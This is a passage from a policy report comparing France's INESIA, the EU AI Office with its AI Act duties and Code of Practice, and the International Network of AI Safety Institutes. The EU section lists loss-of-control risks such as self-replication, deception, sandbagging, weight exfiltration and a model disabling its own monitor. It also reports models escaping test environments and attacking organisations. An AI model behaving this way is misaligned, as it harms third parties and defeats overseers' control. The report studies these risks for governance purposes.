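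Canada's agenda covers bias, misinformation and loss of control, and looks most like the plan Britain published in November 2023. Britain has since dropped bias and built large teams to study control, while Canada has kept the wider agenda. Most of Canada's announced grants go to topics that Britain dropped or never made central.

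## What does France's institute do under the names "evaluation" and "security"?

France's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) is an arrangement under which four existing public bodies work to a common plan. The French government gave it a name and a set of tasks but no legal existence, whereas Canada's institute received government money to distribute. None of the four French bodies came out of the safety camp. Most of what they have said about their joint work concerns compliance with the EU's AI law, the performance of AI products and defence against attackers.

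### Four members and two supervisors

Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, shortly before Paris hosted the AI Action Summit. Its members are:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory;
- PEReN, a unit at the economy ministry that provides expertise on regulating digital platforms.

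The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's directorate for business share control of France's institute. The SGDSN works for the prime minister and watches for threats to the country, while the directorate works to help French companies grow.

The institute's members already had relevant experience. LNE (2025) reports that it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years, in language, image processing and robotics. Inria and PEReN had worked together on a project that studies how platforms such as Amazon and Airbnb set prices and rank offers.

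The idea of a French institute was about a year old by then. In January 2024, the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne had argued in *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* that France was falling behind Britain, the United States and Singapore, and should begin with a centre for evaluating AI. That May, Inria and LNE agreed to set one up. LNE (2024) expected the centre's methods to help put the EU's AI law into practice and to support French initiatives abroad.

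*After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024* (2024), a review of the national AI strategy, says that France was the only EU member state in the international network of safety institutes. It treats this membership as an industrial success, citing it as evidence of French leadership in "trustworthy AI" alongside the tenders France had won for European testing facilities.

Ministers justified INESIA in similar terms. Indiplomacy quotes Chappaz as saying that the institute would help to "build trust" so that people could use AI with confidence. A government dossier, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), also presents INESIA as a way to create trust and calls it "a first in Europe", which is true only if one leaves out the British institute and the EU AI Office.

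### "Sécurité" and "sûreté"

The word "security" in the English version of INESIA's name is weak evidence that France was making the same shift as Britain, which replaced "safety" with "security" two weeks after France launched INESIA. The French words *sécurité* and *sûreté* don't correspond neatly to "safety" and "security".

The meanings of *sécurité* and *sûreté* depend on the industry. In aviation, *sécurité* is the prevention of accidents and *sûreté* is protection against hijackers and bombs. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* is the prevention of accidents, while *sécurité* is broader and also includes protection against sabotage. Computer specialists use *sécurité* for protection against hackers, as ANSSI does in its name.

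Writers on AI haven't settled on either *sûreté* or *sécurité*. The French summary of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), has *sûreté* on its cover and *sécurité* in its running title. Institut Montaigne called the foreign bodies institutes of *sûreté*. The international network of institutes has *sécurité* in its French name, but its research agenda on synthetic content gives the network's aim as advancing the science of both *sûreté* and *sécurité* (Réseau international des instituts pour la sécurité de l'IA, 2025).

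The safety camp's own use of *sécurité* is the best reason not to read much into the word "security" in translations of INESIA's name. The French non-profit Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) is called the French Center for AI Safety in English, and Canada's "safety" institute is an institute of *sécurité* in French. INESIA's name could likewise be translated as the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Safety.

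INESIA's members give a better idea of what "security" means in practice. One of them, ANSSI, divides the subject in *Artificial intelligence (AI)* into the security of AI systems, the use of AI to improve cybersecurity, and defence against attackers who use AI. All three involve human attackers. The British institute also uses "security" for threats from the technology itself, such as a model that evades its supervisors. Those threats don't obviously fit under any of ANSSI's headings.

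### A programme built around the AI Act

In Inria's interview *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, described INESIA as France's contribution to the network of safety institutes, but with "a major difference". INESIA works within the EU's AI Act and deals with any system the Act is meant to regulate, including systems that are neither generative nor advanced.

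Le Voyer said INESIA would supply measurements and test methods for Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. Those articles set requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls safety equipment. They cover risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act deals with the most capable general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which the EU AI Office enforces. Inria's description of INESIA therefore focuses on the part of the law that has least to do with the safety camp.

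Le Voyer said the institute's missions were to build a national research programme, help the regulator apply the Act, and compare the performance and reliability of AI systems, with new benchmarks where necessary. He didn't mention deception, alignment or loss of control. Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, spoke of risks and security, but mainly because companies and the public need to know whether and how to use AI models.

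INESIA's first roadmap is somewhat broader, covering support for regulation, systemic risks, model performance, cybersecurity and synthetic content. Nicolas Roche, who heads the SGDSN, told a parliamentary committee in March 2026 that his office had coordinated the roadmap in 2025, along with national strategies on space, cybersecurity and foreign disinformation (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 40*, 2026).

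Catastrophic risk falls mainly under systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. That makes it one subject in five, with some overlap with cybersecurity, which includes the use of models for attacks. This count of headings can't be converted into a share of money or staff, because INESIA has no accounts of its own and its people work for the four members. One in five may even be too high, since the EU also counts large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk.

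The work on synthetic content is clearly connected to the SGDSN, which also runs Viginum, the French service that detects foreign interference online. Roche told the committee that deepfakes were not especially hard to detect. He was more worried about foreign powers manipulating AI models themselves. This is a concern about what a model can be made to do, but it assumes an enemy such as Russia, which he named first among the countries responsible for interference.

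INESIA's early results mostly measured performance. For the Paris summit, Inria and LNE worked with the government's AI coordinators, the state computing agency GENCI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to rank language models by their performance in French. One test used questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam. Inria also contributed to a report on AI's cybersecurity risks. INESIA has since written about evaluating AI with limited resources.

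The ranking is useful because a French school or ministry can't assume that a model's English scores apply to French. The Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes have done similar work for the same reason. But an exam score doesn't show whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

### The summit that Britain and America did not endorse

The AI Action Summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, after the summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Its five themes were the future of work, innovation, governance, AI for the common good, and trust, which included the safety institutes' joint testing.

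The French government used the occasion to present dozens of projects, including a tool that compares the energy efficiency of more than 200 AI models, a new security ranking of AI systems, and a European foundation for trustworthy AI software. President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of mostly private investment in French AI.

The summit did address security. On the second day, ANSSI ran a cyber-crisis exercise at Campus Cyber, a centre for the security industry near Paris. The agency wanted the exercise to bring AI and cybersecurity specialists closer together (ANSSI, 2025). It counted 57 press articles about the event, which suggests publicity was also an aim.

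About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India, endorsed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They called for AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and devoted much of the statement to access for poorer countries, jobs and energy use. Britain and the United States declined to sign.

Britain and the United States had nearly opposite reasons for not signing the statement. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate texts on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. The American position came across in a speech by Vice President JD Vance, who warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

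So the refusals don't show that Britain and the United States, which founded the institute model, were defending the safety camp against France. The British complaint overlapped with the camp's but was about national security. The American complaint applied to the camp at least as much as to the French hosts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closer to speaking for the camp when he called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more attention to the risks of fast-moving AI.

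The summit is also fairly weak evidence about INESIA. The French government wrote the agenda to attract presidents and investors, and INESIA was eleven days old when the summit ended. Still, the summit shows how senior French politicians ranked their priorities in early 2025, just after they had written the institute's mandate.

### The French part of the safety camp

CeSIA is the clearest French member of the safety camp. In September 2025 it helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The organisers suggested, for example, a ban on systems that can copy themselves without permission. Such restrictions are very different from a French-language leaderboard, and INESIA has no power to impose them.

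CeSIA has also worked with people close to the government. In 2026, during France's G7 presidency, CeSIA and the Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit that brings governments and other organisations together, consulted researchers on AI and cyber risk. They asked which risks researchers understand least and what prevents them from finding out more. Both organisations describe the consultation as in line with the ambitions of the presidency's digital programme.

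The resulting white paper, by the Paris Peace Forum (2026), draws on researchers and funders in ten countries. The Forum's main argument is that too little money goes to finding out what AI systems make possible before criminals or hostile states use it. It also warns that attacks on hospitals, energy grids and banks are changing faster than anyone can track.

Here CeSIA was applying the safety camp's argument for early preparation to cybersecurity, the government's preferred field. French officials already cared about cyberattacks, so they could accept the argument without taking a view on whether AI might escape human control. This is a sensible way to gain influence, but it makes that influence hard to measure.

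The government has partly done what these critics want. In September 2026 Inria launched a 13.5-million-euro research programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). France 2030, the state's investment plan, funds it. The programme meets the demand for more research, but the white paper is unlikely to have caused it, because Inria and LNE had been planning an evaluation programme since May 2024.

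Critics of the safety camp would point out that other French concerns about AI also deserve money and attention. A commission of psychiatrists, lawyers, economists and computer scientists reported to the Élysée, the president's office, on how generative AI affects people's independence of thought and emotional lives, especially children's. Its subjects included AI toys and chatbots that flatter their users.

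### AI moves up the security agenda in 2026

In 2026 France's top leaders began to treat AI as a matter of national security. The alarm began in April, when financial officials warned that new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could threaten banks. CIANum's *IA & cybersécurité*, a note by the government's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, explains one of the dangers. When a software company publishes a fix, it also reveals the flaw, and attackers with AI can exploit it before overstretched organisations install the fix.

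The council, CIANum, didn't want companies to panic. In its English summary, *AI and Cybersecurity*, it advised them to consider a permanent team for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. It also urged Europe to speed up work on a public-private system for evaluating AI models, built around INESIA and leading European AI laboratories. This would give INESIA a much larger role but make its evaluators depend on companies whose products they might have to criticise.

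In August La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported that ANSSI was already receiving many requests to assess products that contain AI, and was looking for a contractor to give a second opinion on how it planned to carry out future evaluations. ANSSI has also issued an opinion on what AI's recent advances in mathematics mean for cryptography.

On 14 October Macron devoted a defence council, a meeting of the president with senior ministers and military leaders, to AI. Loupia (2026) noted in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* that companies' new security duties still depended on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had yet to debate in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline. On 9 November Macron hosted researchers, practitioners and industry figures at the Élysée to discuss AI security, according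 to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Canada and other countries signed the Paris Declaration the same month.

Some of this new attention reflects a desire for more AI. In June the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared military AI an "essential security interest" because France wants to be ready for a major war by 2030 (Ministère des Armées, *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026). In July Inria (2026) published a policy paper on AI agents that had been part of the G7 discussions. Its subtitle includes the words "Deployment, Adoption and Impacts", whereas the British institute studies whether agents could defeat the measures meant to control them.

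INESIA published its first batch of work on 7 December, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The article presents this as an attempt by France, which is far behind the United States and China in building models, to gain influence over AI security. Japan and Singapore have similarly used standards and testing to gain a say over a technology that mostly comes from elsewhere.

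## Does the EU AI Office turn catastrophic-risk priorities into law?

Under EU law, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models in Europe must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including the risk that people will lose control of a model. Since August 2026 the EU AI Office has been able to act against companies that don't. None of the other institutes in this comparison has such powers. But the Office also promotes AI, and the law it enforces is mostly about product safety and people's rights.

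### A regulator with a safety unit inside it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. The Office also represents the Commission in the international network of AI safety institutes, where it is a regulator among bodies that mostly can't issue binding orders.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units. One deals with AI safety, and the others with regulation, robotics, health, innovation policy and "AI for Societal Good". EUbusiness describes the safety unit's task as identifying the systemic risks of very capable models, possible ways to reduce them, and testing methods.

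Besides enforcing the law, the Office helps companies adopt AI and tries to make the EU economy more competitive. Britain separated these jobs when it founded its institute in 2023. An official in Brussels who finds a serious fault in a European model has colleagues whose job is to promote European AI.

### Which models the rules cover

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of part of the Act from an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, includes the legal definition. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

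- it is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
- it can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

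The first condition excludes more risks than any other. A risk that much weaker models pose to the same degree isn't systemic in this sense, however much harm it does.

Legislators explained what they had in mind in a recital, a passage that guides how a law is read without creating duties. They wrote in the European Commission's *Recital 110* that "international approaches" had drawn attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments at Bletchley Park had used the same ten words in November 2023. This is the most direct trace of the Bletchley summit in any of the laws discussed here. The recital also covers CBRN weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, and the same sentence lists bias, discrimination, disinformation and privacy. Like the Declaration, it includes the concerns of both the safety camp and its critics.

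The Act first uses training computation to decide which models count. Under *Article 51*, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A chip performing a thousand trillion of these a second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 such chips would take about 12 days. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the list, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

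Training computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, and companies keep using more of it. The experts who later drafted the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the European Commission to raise it or consider measures of capability. South Korea set its own threshold ten times higher. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* now describes the EU figure as "under review".

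### Four duties and three powers

Since 2 August 2025, companies with models above the threshold have had four extra duties. They must evaluate each model, including by red teaming; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track serious incidents and report them to the Office; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. On 2 August 2026 it gained three powers, which Christoph (2026) describes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Office can demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if the scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require the company to take specific measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover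 or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than 9 billion euros.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Office can order safeguards only if its own evaluation has first given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Companies have to look for dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, as the safety camp wants, but the Office needs evidence before it can demand a particular remedy on the grounds of systemic risk.

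In a guidance note on the new powers, the European Commission called "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and wrote that, in one important way, nothing would change in August. If those talks are not enough, the Office can use its formal powers. Before it requires a measure, it may hold a separate "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers during that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to how the EU settles competition cases. He thinks it could work well if companies make meaningful commitments, but warns that vague assurances would teach them that the Office avoids confrontation.

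### A safety code by outside experts

The Code of Practice explains how a company should assess something like loss of control, which the Act doesn't do. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, officials and campaigners contributed, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all makers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is for those whose models may pose systemic risks.

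The safety camp helped to write that third chapter. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the three working groups responsible for it, while Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired another. They and their colleagues named four risks that every company covered by the chapter has to assess:

| Specified risk | What the company has to consider |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Whether the model makes attacks or accidents involving these weapons and materials easier or more damaging |
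| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on power or water systems |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

The British and American institutes both test for the first and third. The second is the safety camp's central worry, and the drafters described it in the camp's own terms, listing self-replication, deception, "power-seeking behaviour" and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible causes. They also asked companies to consider whether a model can tell when it is being tested and whether it might collude with other models. Their definition of an "insider threat" covers disgruntled employees as well as AI models that try to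 smuggle out their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No other government in this comparison has adopted rules that set out the camp's fears in such detail.

The testing group METR based its *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy for an imaginary AI developer, mainly on a draft of the chapter. METR said the policy aimed to address "potential catastrophic risks". It had returned from the EU's broader term, systemic risk, to the safety camp's own term with little need for adaptation.

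The European Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Christoph expects such a company to receive more requests for information.

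### What a company must do about loss of control before a release

Suppose that a company has signed the Code and wants to release a model that can write software for days without supervision. Loss of control is one of the four specified risks, so the company can't simply decide that it is irrelevant. The chapter takes it through roughly these steps:

1. The company writes a safety framework. It defines levels of dangerous capability that it can measure, including at least one that the model has not reached. One level might be that the model can copy itself to an outside server if somebody helps, and the next that it can do so alone. The company also has to estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest level reached so far.
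2. It works out how control could be lost. In one scenario, the model might be fixing the company's own software and switch off the program that monitors it.
3. It tests the model. The testers need a version with as few safeguards as possible, and at least 20 working days is appropriate in most cases. They have to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Outside evaluators have to test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or an early search has failed to find anyone qualified.
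4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable by the standards in its framework.
5. If the risk is too high, it must not release the model. It adds safeguards, perhaps by monitoring the model's reasoning or restricting who can use it, and then goes through the assessment again.
6. It sends the Office a report by the release date. The report explains why the risk is acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion, and includes test results with at least five random samples from each relevant test.

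The duties continue after release. If the model copied its weights out of the company's systems, the company would have five days to report it after learning that the model was involved.

The procedure is demanding, but the company runs it, setting its own levels and judging its own risks. It doesn't need a licence from the Office. The company may submit its report on the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if it has supplied an interim version and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Britain's institute has sometimes tested models before release, though only with the companies' consent. After release, the Office has more power than the institute, because it can demand the evidence and act on it.

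### Discrimination and other objections

The safety chapter covers fundamental rights, but companies have more freedom to set them aside. Companies must consider five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights (for example, discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression), and then keep only the risks they judge to be systemic. Since much weaker models also discriminate, many cases of bias would probably be excluded at that point. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also distinguishes the broad types of risk from the four that need "particular attention".

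Rights groups complained during the drafting that protection against discrimination was becoming optional. They had a good textual argument, because Recital 110 names bias and discrimination in the same sentence as CBRN weapons and control. The drafters in effect answered with the definition of systemic risk, writing that its "core component" is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. That describes help with designing a pathogen but hardly a sexist hiring tool. The drafters did include some rights concerns under harmful manipulation, such as the exploitation of people because of a protected characteristic.

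Other EU laws are supposed to deal with the rest. In January 2026, for example, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to investigate X over sexual images made with its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). But legislators postponed the AI Act's own rules for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, until 2 December 2027 in a 2026 package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. So the drafters' reply to the rights groups is weaker for now than when they made it.

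Industry complained mainly that the Code was too demanding. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission says the Code is only one way to comply. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral and other European companies had asked for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission refused. Mistral still signed the Code.

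The drafters agreed with industry that the systemic-risk rules should apply only to companies at the frontier, and they worried that a fixed threshold would eventually burden many others.

### Can the Office check what companies tell it?

The AI Office can make little use of a long safety report unless it has staff who can judge whether the tests were any good. Low pay, slow procedures and pressure to recruit from across the EU's member states hampered early hiring, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and the safety unit had no head for a time.

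The drafters praised the Office's technical staff but thought there were far too few of them. In July 2025 they called for a safety unit of 100 people. They cited the British institute as an example, since it sent recruiters to California and paid technical experts well above normal government rates. They also complained that nobody at the Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI.

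In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. The member's question followed revelations about Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes her as saying that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". Britain's institute has more than twice as many technical staff, but it has no law to enforce.

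The Office can make up some of the difference with outside help. It has sought contractors to assist with evaluations for the specified risks, and it can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in the summer of 2026. It also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes Abate's field as the "safety, verification and control" of AI systems. His research overlaps with the safety camp's, but this does not show that the Office recruited from the camp. His duties also include innovation and adoption.

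### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the Office's new powers concerns AI agents that accessed systems they were not supposed to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, complained that Europe had responded to the OpenAI intrusion with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. A Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with AI companies.

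Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that by mid-October the Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient and had sent them formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Announcing them in Dublin, Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

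*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies.

The companies have a possible defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

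Article 55, however, tells companies to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The European Commission also takes the view in its *General FAQ* that internal use can bring a model under the rules if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. This may be why the Office asked whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations.

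The outcome matters to the safety camp because, if the exemption covers these incidents, the EU's rules on loss of control will be weakest during development, when a company may know least about what a new model will do. Britain's institute warned in October that risks were emerging at this stage, but it can only recommend better practice.

### A strong mandate inside a market regulator

The EU has the strongest legal mandate on catastrophic risk of any government in this comparison. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, whereas British and American officials depend on companies' cooperation. The timing of the 2026 amendments also supports this reading, though it has a more mundane explanation. Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems but let enforcement against the makers of frontier models begin on schedule. Christoph notes that the proposal tied the delay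 to technical standards and procedures for checking products, which were not ready. By contrast, the frontier rules already had a Code.

The rest of the law suggests a different identity. *Recital 47*, another passage from the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, treats AI as a component of products such as robots and calls for only safe products to "find their way into the market". The recitals collected in Mishcon de Reya's *EU UK AI Navigator* justify the Act by the need to build trust and protect fundamental rights. Even the definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the EU market. Less than a third of the Office's staff work in the safety unit, and the Commission describes the whole Office as supporting the "development and adoption of trustworthy" AI.

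This second reading describes the Office better. The Office makes companies investigate loss of control but, unlike the British institute, isn't known for its own research on the subject. The safety camp's priorities entered EU law through the Bletchley text and a group of outside drafters, and officials can enforce them without sharing the camp's view of the future.

Putting the priorities into law may make them more durable. A minister can quickly rename an institute or narrow its remit, but removing systemic risk from the AI Act would take new legislation. The four specified risks are less secure because they are in the Code, which its drafters wanted the Commission to review about every two years.

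## What did the International Network promise in 2024, and what has it published since?

The EU's rules on loss of control apply only to models on its own market. The international network to which all eight bodies belong could have spread such priorities to other governments, but its members mentioned neither loss of control nor weapons in their mission statement of November 2024. They have since written mostly about how to run a sound test, and much of their advice applies equally to a bank's chatbot and to a model that might help someone make a bioweapon.

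### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition" to build the Network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists non-binding steps the leaders might take, such as sharing information about models' risks, monitoring safety incidents and creating evaluations together. The leaders also agreed to promote a common scientific understanding through Bengio's International AI Safety Report, so the safety camp had some influence on the evidence from the start. But they described safety as "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", wording that officials concerned mainly with trade could also accept.

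In September Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then the American secretaries of commerce and state, announced that Kenya would be the last of the network's initial members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The others were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but didn't become members, and would take part only through the EU.

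Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, noted that the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible. Countries could join without having an institute. Kenya and Australia had not clearly stated whether they would found one, and France had only a planned evaluation programme. Membership is therefore weak evidence that a government had adopted the British model, and weaker evidence that it shared the safety camp's reasons for that model.

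The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and its institute became the first chair. Britain and the United States shared the organising work behind the scenes. CSIS put the British institute's annual budget at about £50 million ($65 million), when most members had around $10 million.

The United States had practical reasons to lead the Network. The U.S. Department of Commerce wanted to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". CSIS said the Network would also give the U.S. government a direct channel to the EU AI Office, which was about to write rules for frontier developers, almost all of them American.

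### A mission statement without catastrophe

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities:

- **Research:** studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** building common best practices, perhaps through joint exercises.
- **Guidance:** developing shared approaches, for instance to interpreting test results.
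- **Inclusion:** sharing information and tools with countries "at all levels of development".

Each priority comes with the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which let a member decline almost anything.

In their mission statement, the members' strongest words about danger were "potential global risks", in a sentence that begins with AI's "enormous opportunities". They didn't mention catastrophe, loss of control or CBRN, although research on the "risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems" could cover any of these. A year earlier, governments at Bletchley Park had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The statement's brevity can't fully explain the omissions, because the members found room to stress cultural and linguistic diversity, trust, and access to AI's benefits.

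In San Francisco, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also endorsed the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which is closer to the safety camp's methods. The EU AI Office coordinated it with Britain, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). The members wanted assessments to be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many kinds of expertise, repeated over time and reproducible. Assessors could set thresholds and a level of tolerable risk in advance, so that a bad result would lead to a particular precaution. They could give priority to the most severe risks, and they should assess a system during development, before deployment and afterwards. The EU's later Code of Practice similarly sets levels of dangerous capability in advance.

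But the members named no catastrophic danger here either. They asked assessors to consider existing harms, the views of people directly affected, and AI's possible contribution to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Each member could still adapt its assessments to its own laws. A government could use the whole procedure to assess the risk of engineered pandemics or of unfair lending.

### Money for deepfakes, and a separate taskforce for weapons

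The research money announced at the launch was for studying synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound, video and text. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million, mainly to address sexual abuse material, fraud and impersonation.

The United States committed $3.8 million, the Knight Foundation $3 million, South Korea $1.8 million a year and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The AI Safety Fund, a joint venture of frontier developers and philanthropists, added $1 million, and the Omidyar Network $250,000. The total includes only one year of the South Korean and Australian money, although South Korea had promised $7.2 million over four years. It also includes the whole American contribution, which was for responsible AI in countries that receive American aid, although only part of it was for research on synthetic content.

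These harms were already happening, and governments could agree to fight them without settling any argument about superintelligence. The choice of subject is better evidence of the Network's early priorities than the mission statement, because donors had to fund the work.

The United States chaired the Network but organised tests for catastrophic misuse outside it. On the day the Network launched, the American government announced a taskforce, led by its own institute, to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others. The taskforce brought together American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency.

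### What outside experts wanted from the Network

CSIS and Adan et al. both wanted the Network to concentrate on a few technical tasks, but they differed on its purpose. CSIS compared safety to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster because they know they can stop. It hoped that the AI summits would replace "doom and gloom" with "safety for trust, adoption, and innovation". The American institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already made this argument to CSIS, saying that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation".

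Adan and colleagues put more emphasis on severe risks. They especially wanted members to agree on what belongs in a company's safety framework. They warned that existing tests couldn't establish whether an AI system might act autonomously in unexpected ways. They would have let others decide how much risk is acceptable, since that question is more about values than evidence.

The members took up the proposals on testing more fully than those on institutions:

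| Proposal | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Meet about every six months | CSIS | Members have met regularly, often alongside a summit or research conference |
| Agree on testing methods | Both | Members ran joint tests and published guidance in 2026 |
| Consider listing the specific risks to test | CSIS | Neither the mission statement nor the 2026 guidance has such a list |
| Build consensus on companies' safety frameworks | Adan and colleagues | The joint statement covers thresholds only in general terms |
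| Use each member's strengths | CSIS | Different members lead tests and papers |
| Create tiers of membership, with a possible role for Chinese institutions | Adan and colleagues | The Network had the same ten members in July 2026 |
| Set up a small secretariat | Adan and colleagues | Britain became coordinator |

Some of these ideas were common in 2024, so the table can't show that either paper caused the outcome.

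### What Britain and America could safely share

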